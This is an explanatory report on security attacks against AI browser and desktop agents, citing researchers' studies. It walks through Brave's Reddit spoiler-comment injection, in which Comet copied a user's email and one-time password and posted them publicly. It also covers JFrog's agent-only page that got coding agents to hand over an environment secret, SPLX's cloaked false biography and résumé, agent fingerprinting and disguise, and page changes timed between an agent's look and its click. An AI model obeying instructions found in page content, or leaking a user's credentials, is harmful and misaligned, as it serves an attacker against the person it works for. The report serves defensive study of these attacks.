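An attacker can put hidden instructions on a website without running the site or getting a script onto it. In August 2025 the browser company Brave published an attack that used only a Reddit comment. It targeted Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's built-in assistant can read pages, move between sites and click on things for the user. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib put their instructions behind a spoiler tag, which Reddit users normally use to hide plot twists.

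### What the assistant did

In the demonstration, a user opened a Reddit thread containing the comment and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. The assistant read the comment along with the rest of the thread and followed the instructions in it:

1. It opened the user's account page on Perplexity's website and copied the email address.
2. It opened Perplexity's login page at a slightly different address, with an extra dot after the domain name. Browsers treat this as a separate domain, so the user's existing login did not apply. The assistant entered the email address, and Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password.
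3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the password.

The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account without the user doing anything after asking for the summary. One-time passwords usually expire quickly, so a real attacker would have had to watch the thread.

Browsers' same-origin policy normally prevents a script on one website from reading another site's data. It didn't help here because the assistant opened each site as the user would have, with the user's logins, so no script on one site was reading another's data.

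### Whether the text was there before a click

The spoiler text was almost certainly in the DOM from the start. Chaikin and Sahib do not show Reddit's HTML, but nobody clicks the spoiler in the sequence they describe. They also explain that Comet passed part of the page directly to its language model when a user asked for a summary.

Spoilers commonly work this way. In an online discussion of a possible HTML element for spoilers, Seirdy (2023) described how the chat system Matrix marks them up. The text sits inside an ordinary page element, and most apps blur it or black it out until the reader acts. Seirdy added that Reddit and Discord have similar features. If the Reddit comment's hidden text had been missing from the DOM, Comet would have had to open the spoiler before reading the page, and nothing in Brave's account suggests that it did.

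Text behind a spoiler can reach more kinds of reader than text in a collapsed section. *Creating Spoiler Text Using HTML Blocks*, a forum thread for users of the Ghost publishing system, includes a suggestion to use a style rule that makes the text black on black until the pointer passes over it. Only a reader that relies on screenshots would miss this text, as it would white text on a white background.

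The spoiler tag hid the instructions from people, but the assistant would have read the comment with or without the tag. Chaikin and Sahib did not compare the hidden comment with a visible one, so their demonstration doesn't show whether the tag made the attack more likely to succeed. The tag probably made the user less likely to notice the instructions. Accounts of the case are sometimes imprecise about how the instructions were hidden. For example, Vardanyan describes them as white text or HTML comments, which Brave listed as options for attackers who control a page.

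### Fixes and retests

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and made an initial fix |
| 28 July | Brave retested Comet and found the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggested that the flaw was gone |
| 20 August | Brave published the attack |

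After publishing its post, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and sent a new report. This took only days, as Willison (2025) mentioned the update on 25 August in *Agentic Browser Security*, a commentary with the same title as Brave's post. He also noted that Brave was developing a similar assistant, and doubted that anyone could build one safely.

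Perplexity had known about the general problem before Comet's launch in July. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned from the security company. In April 2025 the auditors built several pages that made the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked for a summary. One of these attacks worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent.

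Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But Brave also used a summary request to get at a user's Gmail in the month of the launch. The audit's pages belonged to the attacker and Brave's comment was on someone else's site, but in both cases the assistant treated text from a page as a request from the user.

Brave reported another version in October 2025. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, the researchers wrote instructions in faint blue on a yellow background, and Comet read them from a screenshot the user had taken. Instructions behind a blacked-out spoiler would not have reached a system that reads text from screenshots.

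Perplexity later released BrowseSafe, a detector that checks web content while the agent works. The Decoder reported that it caught 91% of attacks on Perplexity's own benchmark. Attacks in HTML comments were easier to detect than attacks in visible places such as page footers, so a detector may still catch an instruction that people can't see.

### The position in 2026

Comet remained open to related attacks in 2026. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had got past the safeguards of Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, among others. LayerX presented its requests as part of a game with made-up rules. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reported that all six products LayerX tested leaked data and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem.

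*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) covers attacks that carry data from one website to another, as Brave's did. They succeeded in 15 of 30 runs against Comet with GitHub as the destination, and in 20 of 30 runs against Atlas with Reddit as the destination. Neither this study nor LayerX's repeated the exact spoiler-comment attack, so it is unclear whether it would still work.

Copying an old attack would probably fail more often than writing a new one. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Perplexity and Purdue University tested injections, most of them from live websites, on agents built with seven models. The injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks in their original wording. An automated attacker then revised each one up to 63 times in response to the agent's behaviour, and the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%.

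Brave's attack had to make the assistant log in and post a reply, not just distort a summary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found such attacks harder. Against Claude Sonnet 5, revised injections changed the agent's answer in 41% of the relevant tasks but succeeded in only 8% of those that required changing something in an application. Against Kimi K2, they succeeded in 91% of that second group, so the difficulty depends heavily on the model. The researchers ran these agents in a test environment and did not test Comet.

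Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers ask the user before any sensitive action, such as sending an email. If Comet had asked before posting the Reddit reply, the user would have had a chance to stop the attack, wherever the instructions were on the page. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later summary from Brave's side, credits OpenAI with adopting several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent asks for approval of sensitive operations, while Comet continues on its own once a task has started.

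Fewer people may now use the feature that Brave attacked, because Perplexity began charging credits for Comet's browser control in September 2026 (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). This was a change to the subscription, not a security fix.

### Why a comment needs less access than a script

Sites that accept comments normally remove scripts from them, because a script could attack everyone who opens the page. They cannot remove ordinary sentences in the same way. Reddit also lets commenters hide text behind a spoiler by pressing a button, according to Guiding Tech's *How to Use Reddit Spoiler Tag*, so an attacker can hide instructions in a comment without writing code or breaking into anything.

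In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that assumes this level of access. It observes an agent running on the attacker's own computer, then places instructions in comments, profiles or messages that any user of a site could write. It found 44 attacks on four web applications.

Attackers already use such places. Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected 38,675 pages with injections, including 32,187 with injections from live websites. Comments and other user-generated blocks held 9,960 of the injections, shared documents 8,432, and emails and messages 3,654. Together these make up 57% of the collection. This is only a rough guide to the web, because the researchers found their pages through a browser agent's traffic and moved some injections to a different part of the page.

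A commenter also has less control than the owner of a scam site, and cannot set a timer or show the text only to visitors that look automated. A moderator can open the spoiler and delete the comment. The comment's place in the thread may matter too. In Vardanyan's agent, a small model shortens long pages before the main model reads them, with instructions to keep only the first five items of a repetitive list. If the small model treated a thread as such a list, an instruction in the fortieth comment would probably not reach the main model unless the main model requested the missing part.

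### Collapsed, hover and click-loaded text

Many other website features show text only after a visitor acts. Two features that look identical may differ in whether the text is already in the DOM. In this table, the summariser reads all the DOM text once, after the page loads, and the browser agent works from accessibility snapshots.

| Feature | Does the summariser get the text without acting? | Must the agent act to get it? | Does an ordinary visitor see it? |
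|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiler | yes | no | only after clicking |
| Collapsed section | yes | yes, by opening it | only after opening it |
| Tab with its text already in the page | yes | yes, by selecting it | only after selecting it |
| Tab that a script fills when selected | no | yes, by selecting it | only after selecting it |
| "Read more" that cuts off text already in the page | yes | usually not | the opening lines, and the rest after clicking |
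| "Read more" that requests the rest of the text | no | yes, by clicking | the opening lines, and the rest after clicking |
| Tooltip that a style rule hides | yes | usually, by hovering | only on hovering |
| Tooltip that a script creates on hover | no | yes, by hovering | only on hovering |
| Panel loaded on click | no | yes, by clicking | only after clicking |

These entries follow from how browsers treat typical versions of each feature, and individual sites and agents will differ. An agent that receives all the DOM text gets the same words as the summariser before it acts, but an agent that uses only screenshots must act to see the text in every row, including the first.

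"Read more" links vary the most. Some sites put a whole review in the page and use styling to cut it off after three lines. The rest of the review still counts as displayed text, so a snapshot normally includes it. Other sites hide the remaining paragraphs completely, and those paragraphs behave like a collapsed section. Other links open a new page, so a summariser that reads only the current page will miss the rest.

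An agent can receive an invisible tooltip's text without hovering over the button if the page's author has linked the tooltip to the button as a description for screen readers.

The site decides which of these features are available for comments and reviews. It may automatically add a "read more" link to a long review, which lets a customer praise the product in the visible lines and put an instruction further down without needing permission to use the feature.

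### How agents hover and click

Browser agents have tools that can reveal this text. In the snapshots that Vardanyan's agent uses, each element has a reference number. To open a panel, the model calls a click tool with the panel's number. The agent also has a hover tool because menus and tooltips often require hovering. After each action, the software sends the model a new snapshot, so the model receives any instruction the action revealed without requesting it.

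The model has to decide whether to open a panel before seeing what is inside. A snapshot might contain a button labelled "Cancellation policy" but not the text of the policy. If the traveller from the earlier example asks whether a hotel booking is refundable, the agent has good reason to press that button but little reason to open a panel about the building's history.

Hover text can also appear by accident. When software moves a simulated mouse pointer to a button to click it, the pointer may trigger the button's tooltip. If the software instead triggers the click directly in the page, the tooltip stays closed, so two agents that click the same button can read different text.

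An instruction in a tooltip may be hard to find afterwards, because the tooltip usually disappears when the pointer moves away and Vardanyan's agent keeps only the latest snapshot, along with its own short notes on earlier steps. If the instruction influenced the agent, an investigator might find the resulting action in the notes but not the words that caused it. The developers would need to save every snapshot to be sure of finding those words.

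### Thin evidence from controlled tests

Controlled evidence on instructions behind a click or a hover is thin. No published experiment appears to have put the same instruction in open text, behind a click and behind a hover, and then compared how often agents followed it. Such an experiment would need to measure two things separately:

chance of success = chance that the agent reveals the text × chance that it follows the text once revealed

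If an agent opened a panel in 30% of runs and followed the instruction in 20% of those, the attack would succeed in 6% of runs. An attacker could make the agent open the panel more often by choosing one that the task requires. The tool that Syros and colleagues built already does something similar. It monitors an agent during an ordinary task and ranks the page elements the agent encounters.

Several studies come close to this case. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), agents see an ordinary-looking notice with a button. The button's destination appears only in the HTML, and clicking it can start a download or lead to a fake sign-in page. The click reveals the harm but no new instruction, because the later pages contain only standard interface text.

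*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) provides evidence that agents readily click attackers' buttons. Buttons accounted for 735 of 948 successful attacks, and links for the other 213. Buttons also succeeded much more often than links in a smaller test that paired each button with an equivalent link. The buttons were themselves the attack, so these results do not show how often an agent would open an unrelated panel and obey the text inside.

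Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, placed instructions in visible text, hidden text, links and the labels that screen readers use, but not behind a hover or a click. They compared six versions of the software that connects a model to a browser. Agent-E, which extracts the parts of a page that seem relevant to the task, stopped 79% of the web-based attacks at the page-reading stage, while none of the others stopped more than 19% there. In a smaller test, giving Agent-E's model every page element reduced that share only from 57% to 51%, so the filtering explains a small part of its advantage.

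A high success rate doesn't by itself show that an injected instruction caused an agent's behaviour. In the same study, Wu and colleagues included pages with a risky element, such as an unnecessary credit card field, but no injected instruction. One agent, SeeAct, acted unsafely on 50% of these pages and on 49% of the pages with instructions. A test of click-gated text would need a similar comparison, with a harmless sentence in the same panel.

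Chen, Zhang and colleagues sorted their injections into 18 kinds of location, none of which is a collapsed section, a tooltip that appears on hover or a panel that loads on click. Their method would also have tended to exclude such text, because they kept a page only if the injection appeared in all four versions of it, including a full-page screenshot, and otherwise moved the injection and tried again. The lack of categories for these features is therefore poor evidence that attackers avoid them.

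### Is text hidden if anyone can click on it?

Text behind a spoiler tag is only partly hidden, because a person can open it as easily as an agent can. Collapsed sections are useful and very common, so finding an instruction in one is weak evidence that its author meant to deceive. A security tool that treated every collapsed section as suspicious would flag most FAQ pages. Anyone who suspects the comment can also open it, which makes it easier to investigate than text that a script deletes.

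The user in Brave's demonstration could have clicked to reveal the comment, but that offered no protection because the assistant read and acted on it after a single request for a summary. By the time the user thought to open the spoiler, the assistant could already have posted the password in the thread. People ask for summaries so that they don't have to read everything on a page, let alone click to reveal hidden text.

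A person who did open the spoiler would also have been in little danger, since few people would send a stranger their password just because a Reddit comment told them to. In a dispute over whether its software must obey sites' rules for automated visitors, Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. But a human assistant could have read the same hidden comment and left it out of the summary.

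## A documentation site that showed agents a different page

Everyone who opened the Reddit thread received the same comment and could reveal it with a click, but a website's owner can send an instruction only to AI agents. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a test site, built at the software security company JFrog, that did this.

### A page that asked for a secret

The site gave people ordinary documentation for an API. When a script on the server classified a visitor as an AI agent, the site sent a different page, with instructions to authenticate before reading the documentation by supplying the value of a particular environment variable. Programmers often keep secret keys in environment variables, which are named settings on a computer. The page also included the command for reading the value, although Zychlinski admitted that this made the request look more dubious. In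 the full version of the attack, the site then sends the agent the real documentation, so the user gets a normal answer.

Zychlinski tried the site with Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent can run commands on the programmer's computer. The attack succeeded whether the agent ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The paper does not give the number of trials, so the result could come from a single run per model. It also leaves out the user's request and whether Cursor asked for permission before running the command. All three companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

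Zychlinski did not compare this site with one that sent the same demand to everyone, so the test shows that the agents obeyed the demand, but not that cloaking made them more likely to obey. Cloaking helps an attacker because fewer people can notice the attack. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* explains that a scan of the page sent to people cannot find the instruction, because that page doesn't contain it. A scanner that the server misidentified as an agent would receive the demand as visible text. The demand needed no invisible styling, so removing hidden elements, one of Zychlinski's proposed defences, would have left it in place.

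The test is weak evidence of how well websites can recognize agents. The site was internal, so its server probably had few kinds of visitor to tell apart, while a public site would have to distinguish agents from many kinds of browser and bot. The paper also does not report which signal the server used to identify Cursor.

### A false biography and an inflated résumé

A server can also tell visitors apart by checking only the User-Agent string, one line of the request. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), from the AI security company SPLX, describes two tests in which the company's servers did this.

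One test used a website for an invented designer. People saw a pleasant portfolio, but visitors that identified themselves as ChatGPT or Perplexity got a page describing her as a saboteur and listing made-up failures and ethical violations. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the false account. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity warned that the page might be unreliable.

For the other test, SPLX wrote a job posting and five résumés, and showed AI visitors an inflated version of one résumé. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100, the highest of the five. When SPLX gave the same model downloaded copies of the résumés shown to human visitors, the candidate scored 26, the lowest. The other four candidates got the same scores both times, which suggests that the inflated résumé caused the change, rather than the switch from live pages to files. SPLX reports only one ranking from the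 live pages and one from the files.

It is unclear how the server recognised Atlas. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note in *FP-Agent* that many browser agents send the same generic User-Agent strings as ordinary browsers. SPLX writes that Atlas read the résumés in its "retrieval mode", so the server may have recognised a separate ChatGPT fetcher working for Atlas. If so, a user could have had the honest résumé open in Atlas while the assistant scored the inflated one.

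SPLX's two altered pages contained false statements but no instructions for an AI system, and the models treated those statements like any other text. SPLX describes the résumé test as "No injection, no exploit". JFrog's page was an indirect prompt injection because it contained an instruction for the agent to hand over a secret.

This difference affects which defences can work. A filter that looks for instructions might catch JFrog's demand but not the résumé, which contains none. Asking the user before sending a secret could stop JFrog's attack, but ranking job applicants involves no sensitive action that would prompt a question. Someone would have to check the résumé's claims or compare it with another copy. Candidates can lie on a public résumé too, but a former colleague might read that one and object.

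The Hacker News compared SPLX's method with search-engine cloaking, in which a site tries to improve its ranking by showing search crawlers a different page from the one people see. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, point out that a person who clicked on the search result would see the real page and could notice the trick. Someone who reads only an assistant's answer doesn't see that page, so they can't notice the difference. The paper's measurements suggest, however, that few popular sites serve agents altered content.

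### How a site recognises an automated visitor

Zychlinski lists several kinds of evidence that a site could use, and later studies add more:

| Signal | What the site looks for | When the site can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | a User-Agent string such as ChatGPT-User | with the first request | any program can copy or omit the name |
| Network address | an AI company's published address, or a data centre's | with the first request | an agent on the user's computer has the user's address |
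| Connection and headers | unusual encryption settings or missing headers | with the first request | an agent in an ordinary browser may look normal |
| Browser properties | an automation flag, or an odd screen size or set of fonts | after a script has run | software can change them |
| Failure to run scripts | no sign that the page's script ran | after the first page | many simple programs that are not AI also run no scripts |
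| Behaviour | a jumping pointer, pasted text or sudden scrolling | after the visitor has acted | the site needs time to observe it |

The automation flag is a browser property called `navigator.webdriver`, which is true when automation software controls the browser. Developers use the same software to test their websites, so the flag is not specific to AI. Some agents also leave the flag off or hide it.

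IP addresses identify some agents much better than others. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses belonged to data centres or similar hosting. For two other agents, Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use, the figures were 1% and 2%, because these services sent their traffic through home internet connections. Agents running on the researchers' own computers had the same addresses as the researchers.

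A site can also identify an agent from its request headers before any script runs. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI always identified their browser as headless Chrome and never sent the header for a user's preferred language. Skyvern sent that header and identified its browser as an ordinary one.

The assistants that don't run scripts are easy to tell apart from people. A site can include a script that sends a message to the server, and if no message arrives, the visitor probably didn't run it. By then the server has already sent the first page, so it can use this evidence only for later requests, whereas the visitor's declared name is available immediately.

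### Decisions made on the server and in the browser

If a server sends agents a different page based on their name, address or headers, the rule for choosing the page stays on the server. Someone who saves the page gets only the version the server chose for them, with no sign that another exists.

A script in the page can examine browser properties and behaviour, but the site must first send the script to the visitor. An investigator can therefore read the code, though it may be hard to understand. The investigator can also change the properties the script examines and see whether the page changes. Chen, Chen and Karray cite earlier research that found cloaking code of this kind in phishing pages.

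Some sites could combine the two by using a script to measure the browser and send the results to the server, which then decides what text to return. An investigator would find the measuring code but neither the server's rule nor the text meant for agents. The code alone would be weak evidence of an attack, because many sites measure browsers to prevent fraud. Zychlinski lists the automation flag among the things the server checks, but the flag exists in the browser, so a server could learn its value only through a script like this.

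A server's rule can be difficult to test from outside. Investigators can copy an agent's name, but they cannot send requests from OpenAI's or Anthropic's addresses, so a site that checks both would send them the harmless page. They would have to ask the company's own product to fetch the page and then work out what it received.

### How reliably sites can tell agents from people

Three studies from 2026 found that a site can identify current agents very accurately when it combines several signals. The researchers behind *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* recorded 1,383 visits by people, six agents and other automated tools. They then trained a program to name the visitor from different kinds of evidence:

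| Evidence | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Encryption settings only | 45.4% |
| Network address only | 59.6% |
| Address and encryption settings | 80.6% |
| Browser properties only | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

The human visits came from two Linux computers belonging to the researchers, so the program did not have to handle the variety of real visitors.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria used a broader human sample of 56 students on their own computers, along with seven agents that each completed 1,000 tasks. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when a program makes no mistakes and falls when it misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it. Browser properties alone gave a score of 0.82, partly because Atlas, Claude's browser extension and Browser Use looked identical on the same Mac. Behaviour gave 0.999. For example, the agents' pointers jumped straight to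 each button, while people's moved across the page.

When the program used only behavioural data, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task it had not seen in training. Adding browser properties brought the score back above 0.93. The program had to choose among groups it already knew, so the study does not show how it would classify a new agent.

Kang and colleagues identified every visitor correctly using 30 runs of each of six agents, but after only three requests their program's F1 score was just above 0.6. Wang and colleagues needed about a minute of activity to get the best results from combining behaviour with browser properties. A site could use these methods to decide what to show later in a visit, but they are too slow for choosing the first page.

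An attacker doesn't need to recognise every agent. In Zychlinski's design, the server sends the harmless page to any visitor it cannot identify, so an agent it fails to recognise is not attacked. Mistaking a person for an agent is worse for the attacker, because that person may see the attack and report it.

Such mistakes can be common even with an accurate test. Suppose that 100 of a site's 10,000 visitors are agents, and that its test catches all of them but also flags 1% of people. It would flag 99 people, so almost half of the flagged visitors would be human. A check for the name ChatGPT-User avoids this problem because people's browsers don't normally use that name. This check, the simplest in SPLX's tests, is therefore also one of the safest for an attacker, as long as the targeted agents keep sending names that identify them.

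### Disguising agents as ordinary browsers

Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their User-Agent strings, screen sizes and other properties to look like human visitors. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* repeats this advice. A server that can't recognise an agent will send it the same page as everyone else. SPLX's server, for example, would have sent the honest résumé to a fetcher with Chrome's User-Agent string.

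AI companies also have a commercial reason to do this. When Chen, Chen and Karray's test program identified itself as an AI agent, many sites refused it. Between 61% and 69% of these refusals disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome. Kang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare report that Perplexity had disguised its crawlers as ordinary visitors to get around sites' rules.

A partial disguise can make an agent easier to recognise. Crawl4AI, an open-source tool for collecting web pages, has a stealth mode that changed some browser properties and created combinations that real browsers rarely have. Browser Use's stealth mode sent requests from IP addresses that Google and Cloudflare distrusted. Both tools passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3 check in their normal modes but failed it in stealth mode. Randomising individual properties, as Zychlinski suggests, could also make an agent easier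 to recognise unless the combination matches a real computer. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) showed that a thorough, coordinated disguise can pass many current checks, so agents may not remain as recognisable as the other studies suggest.

Site owners have legitimate reasons to know who is visiting. They may want to limit server load, charge AI companies for access, or block crawlers that collect training data while letting an agent book a train ticket. If every agent imitates a person, owners cannot tell agents apart by name and may block useful ones along with fraudulent ones. Current tools already struggle with agents that don't identify themselves. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots.

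Amazon went to court to keep Perplexity's AI agent off its site. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, a US appeals court lifted an order that had stopped the agent from buying things on Amazon for its users. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court regarded the user, rather than Perplexity, as the one accessing the site. The court left its ruling in place in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Whether an agent should have to identify itself is a separate question.

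Disguising an agent helps the user only against sites that treat agents differently. It would not have helped against the Reddit comment. An attacker who can no longer recognise agents could also go back to sending everyone the same page and hiding the instruction with styling.

### Signed identities

Web Bot Auth identifies agents openly instead of disguising them. The agent's operator adds a cryptographic signature to each request, which lets the site confirm who sent it, whatever address it came from. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this a "passport for agents". ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests, and a working group adopted a draft of the protocol in September 2026, according to *terms.txt* (2026). The draft still lacks a standard way to show that a user has authorised the agent to act.

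Sites now refuse some honest agents because anyone can copy their names, and signatures would help those agents. When Chen, Chen and Karray imitated Anthropic's fetcher, sites refused them some pages. The real fetcher, which sites can recognise by its IP address, received most of those pages. The researchers favour signatures partly because small developers could use them without owning a block of IP addresses.

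But signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues report that Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern do not sign. A signature also identifies the sender but does not prove that an AI model is reading the page. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that ordinary automated scripts can use agent software to pose as agents. If sites trust only signed visitors, they may restrict anonymous agents, including harmless ones.

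A signature does not protect the user from cloaking, because it identifies the agent to the site but gives the agent no information about the site. It could even help an attacker by confirming that a request came from a particular company's agent. SPLX recommends that AI companies adopt bot authentication, but this would not have stopped either of its tests, since those servers already relied on visitors identifying themselves honestly. An agent could sign its normal requests while a separate checker, presenting itself as an ordinary browser, visits the same page and compares the results.

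Zychlinski also proposes splitting the agent into a planner, which decides what to do, and an executor with few privileges, which reads web pages. This would limit the damage without hiding the agent's identity. In the JFrog test, the agent that read the page could also run commands on the user's computer. An executor without access to environment variables could not have supplied the secret, whichever page the server sent. The executor would still have to avoid passing the page's demand to the planner as a normal step in the task.

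## Pages that change between an agent's look and its click

A site that sends everyone the same page can still mislead an agent by changing the page before the agent clicks. After a browser agent captures a page, its language model usually takes several seconds to choose an action, and the page's scripts keep running in the meantime. A click that was right for the captured page may therefore be wrong by the time the agent makes it.

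Security researchers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, and first encountered it in operating systems. A program checks that a file is safe and then opens whatever now has that file's name. An attacker who swaps the file between those two steps can make the program open a different one. Operating systems can often combine the check and the use into one step. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomicity for Agents* that browsers give an outside program no standard way to keep a page from changing while the program decides what to do.

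*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. That is long enough for a script to put something new under the pointer, which takes only a fraction of a second.

This can happen without an attacker. On the Forbes home page, Jiang and colleagues saw an advertisement load late and cover part of the area where a reader would click to continue. A person would notice the advertisement and avoid it, but an agent that had already chosen where to click could open it.

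In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether such failures come from the delay or from the difficulty of following a changing screen. They gave an agent the same changing screens on the same schedule under two conditions. The agent succeeded 29% of the time when the task moved on while the model was thinking. It succeeded 96% of the time when a correct response remained valid however long the agent took, so the changing screens alone caused little trouble.

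### Ten agents and fourteen test cases

Jiang and colleagues built a set of tests called DYNWEB to measure how often page changes cause agents to do the wrong thing. It has nine purpose-built pages, which change on a fixed schedule, and five cases on real websites.

In one case, the user asks the agent to enter an article site and summarise the article. The page shows a button that leads to the article, but after the agent captures the page, a subscription prompt appears with its own button in exactly the same place. Seven of the ten agents clicked there and ended up in the subscription process.

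| What changes | Example | Test cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | a subscription prompt covers the button | 3 built, 2 real | 7 of 10 |
| Data | a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit | 4 built, 3 real | 10 of 10 |
| Time limit | a one-time password expires before the agent enters it | 2 built | 10 of 10 |

All ten agents were open source. Of the 140 combinations of agent and test case, 125 ended in failure. The study records each combination as a success or a failure, so it doesn't show whether an agent failed every time or only sometimes.

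Only Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed every layout test. They choose a particular page element to click, while the other seven agents choose a point on the screen. Midscene, one of the seven, also reads the page's structure, but this didn't help because it still clicks by position.

Browser automation tools can add some protection when an agent clicks. Playwright, one such tool, checks before a click whether another element, usually an overlay, would receive it instead, according to its guide *Auto-waiting*. If so, Playwright waits and eventually reports an error. Developers can turn this check off, and it does not protect against every swap. In the guide's example, a site replaces a disabled "Sign Up" button with a new one, and Playwright clicks the replacement. This is convenient for someone testing a website, but an attacker's replacement button could receive the click in the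 same way.

Choosing an element does not protect against a price change, because the "buy" button is still the right button. In the ticket test, the next page did not show the new price, so the agent had no second chance to notice it.

Some of these failures are much more serious than others. In one real-site test, the agent had to find Apple's current share price on Yahoo Finance, and its answer counted as a failure if the price had changed by the time it responded. The password test shows that slow agents can get stuck, but only someone who wants the task to fail would gain from that. The layout tests are closer to an attack, although DYNWEB measures only the wrong click, not what an attacker could do next.

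A dishonest site owner may not need to change the page between an agent's look and its click, since the owner could make the article button lead to the subscription page from the start. A late change mainly helps the owner hide the trick from anyone who inspects the page before then. The timing probably matters more when someone else controls the element that appears late, such as an advertiser whose banner receives a click meant for the article.

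### Changing the page under a desktop agent

Xu tested a similar attack on agents that control a whole desktop. The attacker already had code running in the user's desktop session, which could happen through a malicious application or browser extension. This is much more access than a commenter or an ordinary website has.

The agent's task was to place an order on a checkout page. One second after the agent took a screenshot, the attacker's code switched on a transparent layer covering the page. When the agent clicked "Place Order", the layer received the click and sent the form to the attacker's address. The attack worked in every trial with Claude Opus 4.6 (15 on each of three tasks) and Qwen3.6-plus, and in 91.1% of trials with GPT-4o.

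These results are weaker evidence about timing than they appear. The page looked identical before and after the change, so an agent relying on screenshots would probably have clicked the layer even if it had been there from the start. Xu did not test this. Another of his attacks depends more clearly on the delay. The attacker's code kept a window hidden until after the screenshot, then visibly placed it over the order button. Claude clicked the window in all 45 trials, GPT-4o in 57.8% of trials, and Qwen3.6-plus in none, because the models aimed at slightly different points on the screen.

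*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case that also combines timing with concealment. The researchers placed an "Enter the blog" button over a hidden payment form on another site, and OpenAI's Operator agent clicked it, triggering a simulated payment. They attribute this to a page changing after the agent has looked, but in the set-up they describe, the overlay was already in place. OpenAI has since introduced protections against the attacks the researchers reported.

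Many kinds of agent have a delay between observing something and acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes attacks that redirected the actions of six Android agents, each on at least 10 of 15 tasks. In a separate paper with the same main title, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that check a file or other resource and rely on it in a later step. Their three defences together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

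### Re-checking the page before acting

Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the page while the model generates its next action. It uses two browser features that report changes to the DOM and to the size of elements. Just before the agent acts, the software checks whether any changes were recorded. If so, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

A sample agent published by OpenAI had failed all 14 cases, but with this check added, it failed none of them in ten runs each. A warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates made no difference, because the model still had only the old page. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

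A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. An attacker who relies on a timer has to hit that gap without knowing how long the model will think. Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the attacker's best chance, assuming that every thinking time within a certain range is equally likely:

best chance = remaining gap ÷ (longest thinking time − shortest thinking time)

With thinking times between 10 and 15 seconds, the formula gives a success rate of 0.13 ÷ 5, or 2.6%. The attacks succeeded less often in practice, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed at 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. Real thinking times do not fit the formula's assumption exactly, which may explain some of the difference.

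Repeated changes would not help the attacker much, because any change before the check would cancel the click. But a page's scripts can also react when the pointer reaches a button, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how fast the model is. The stress test covered only timed changes, so its low success rates may not apply to a page that reacts to the pointer.

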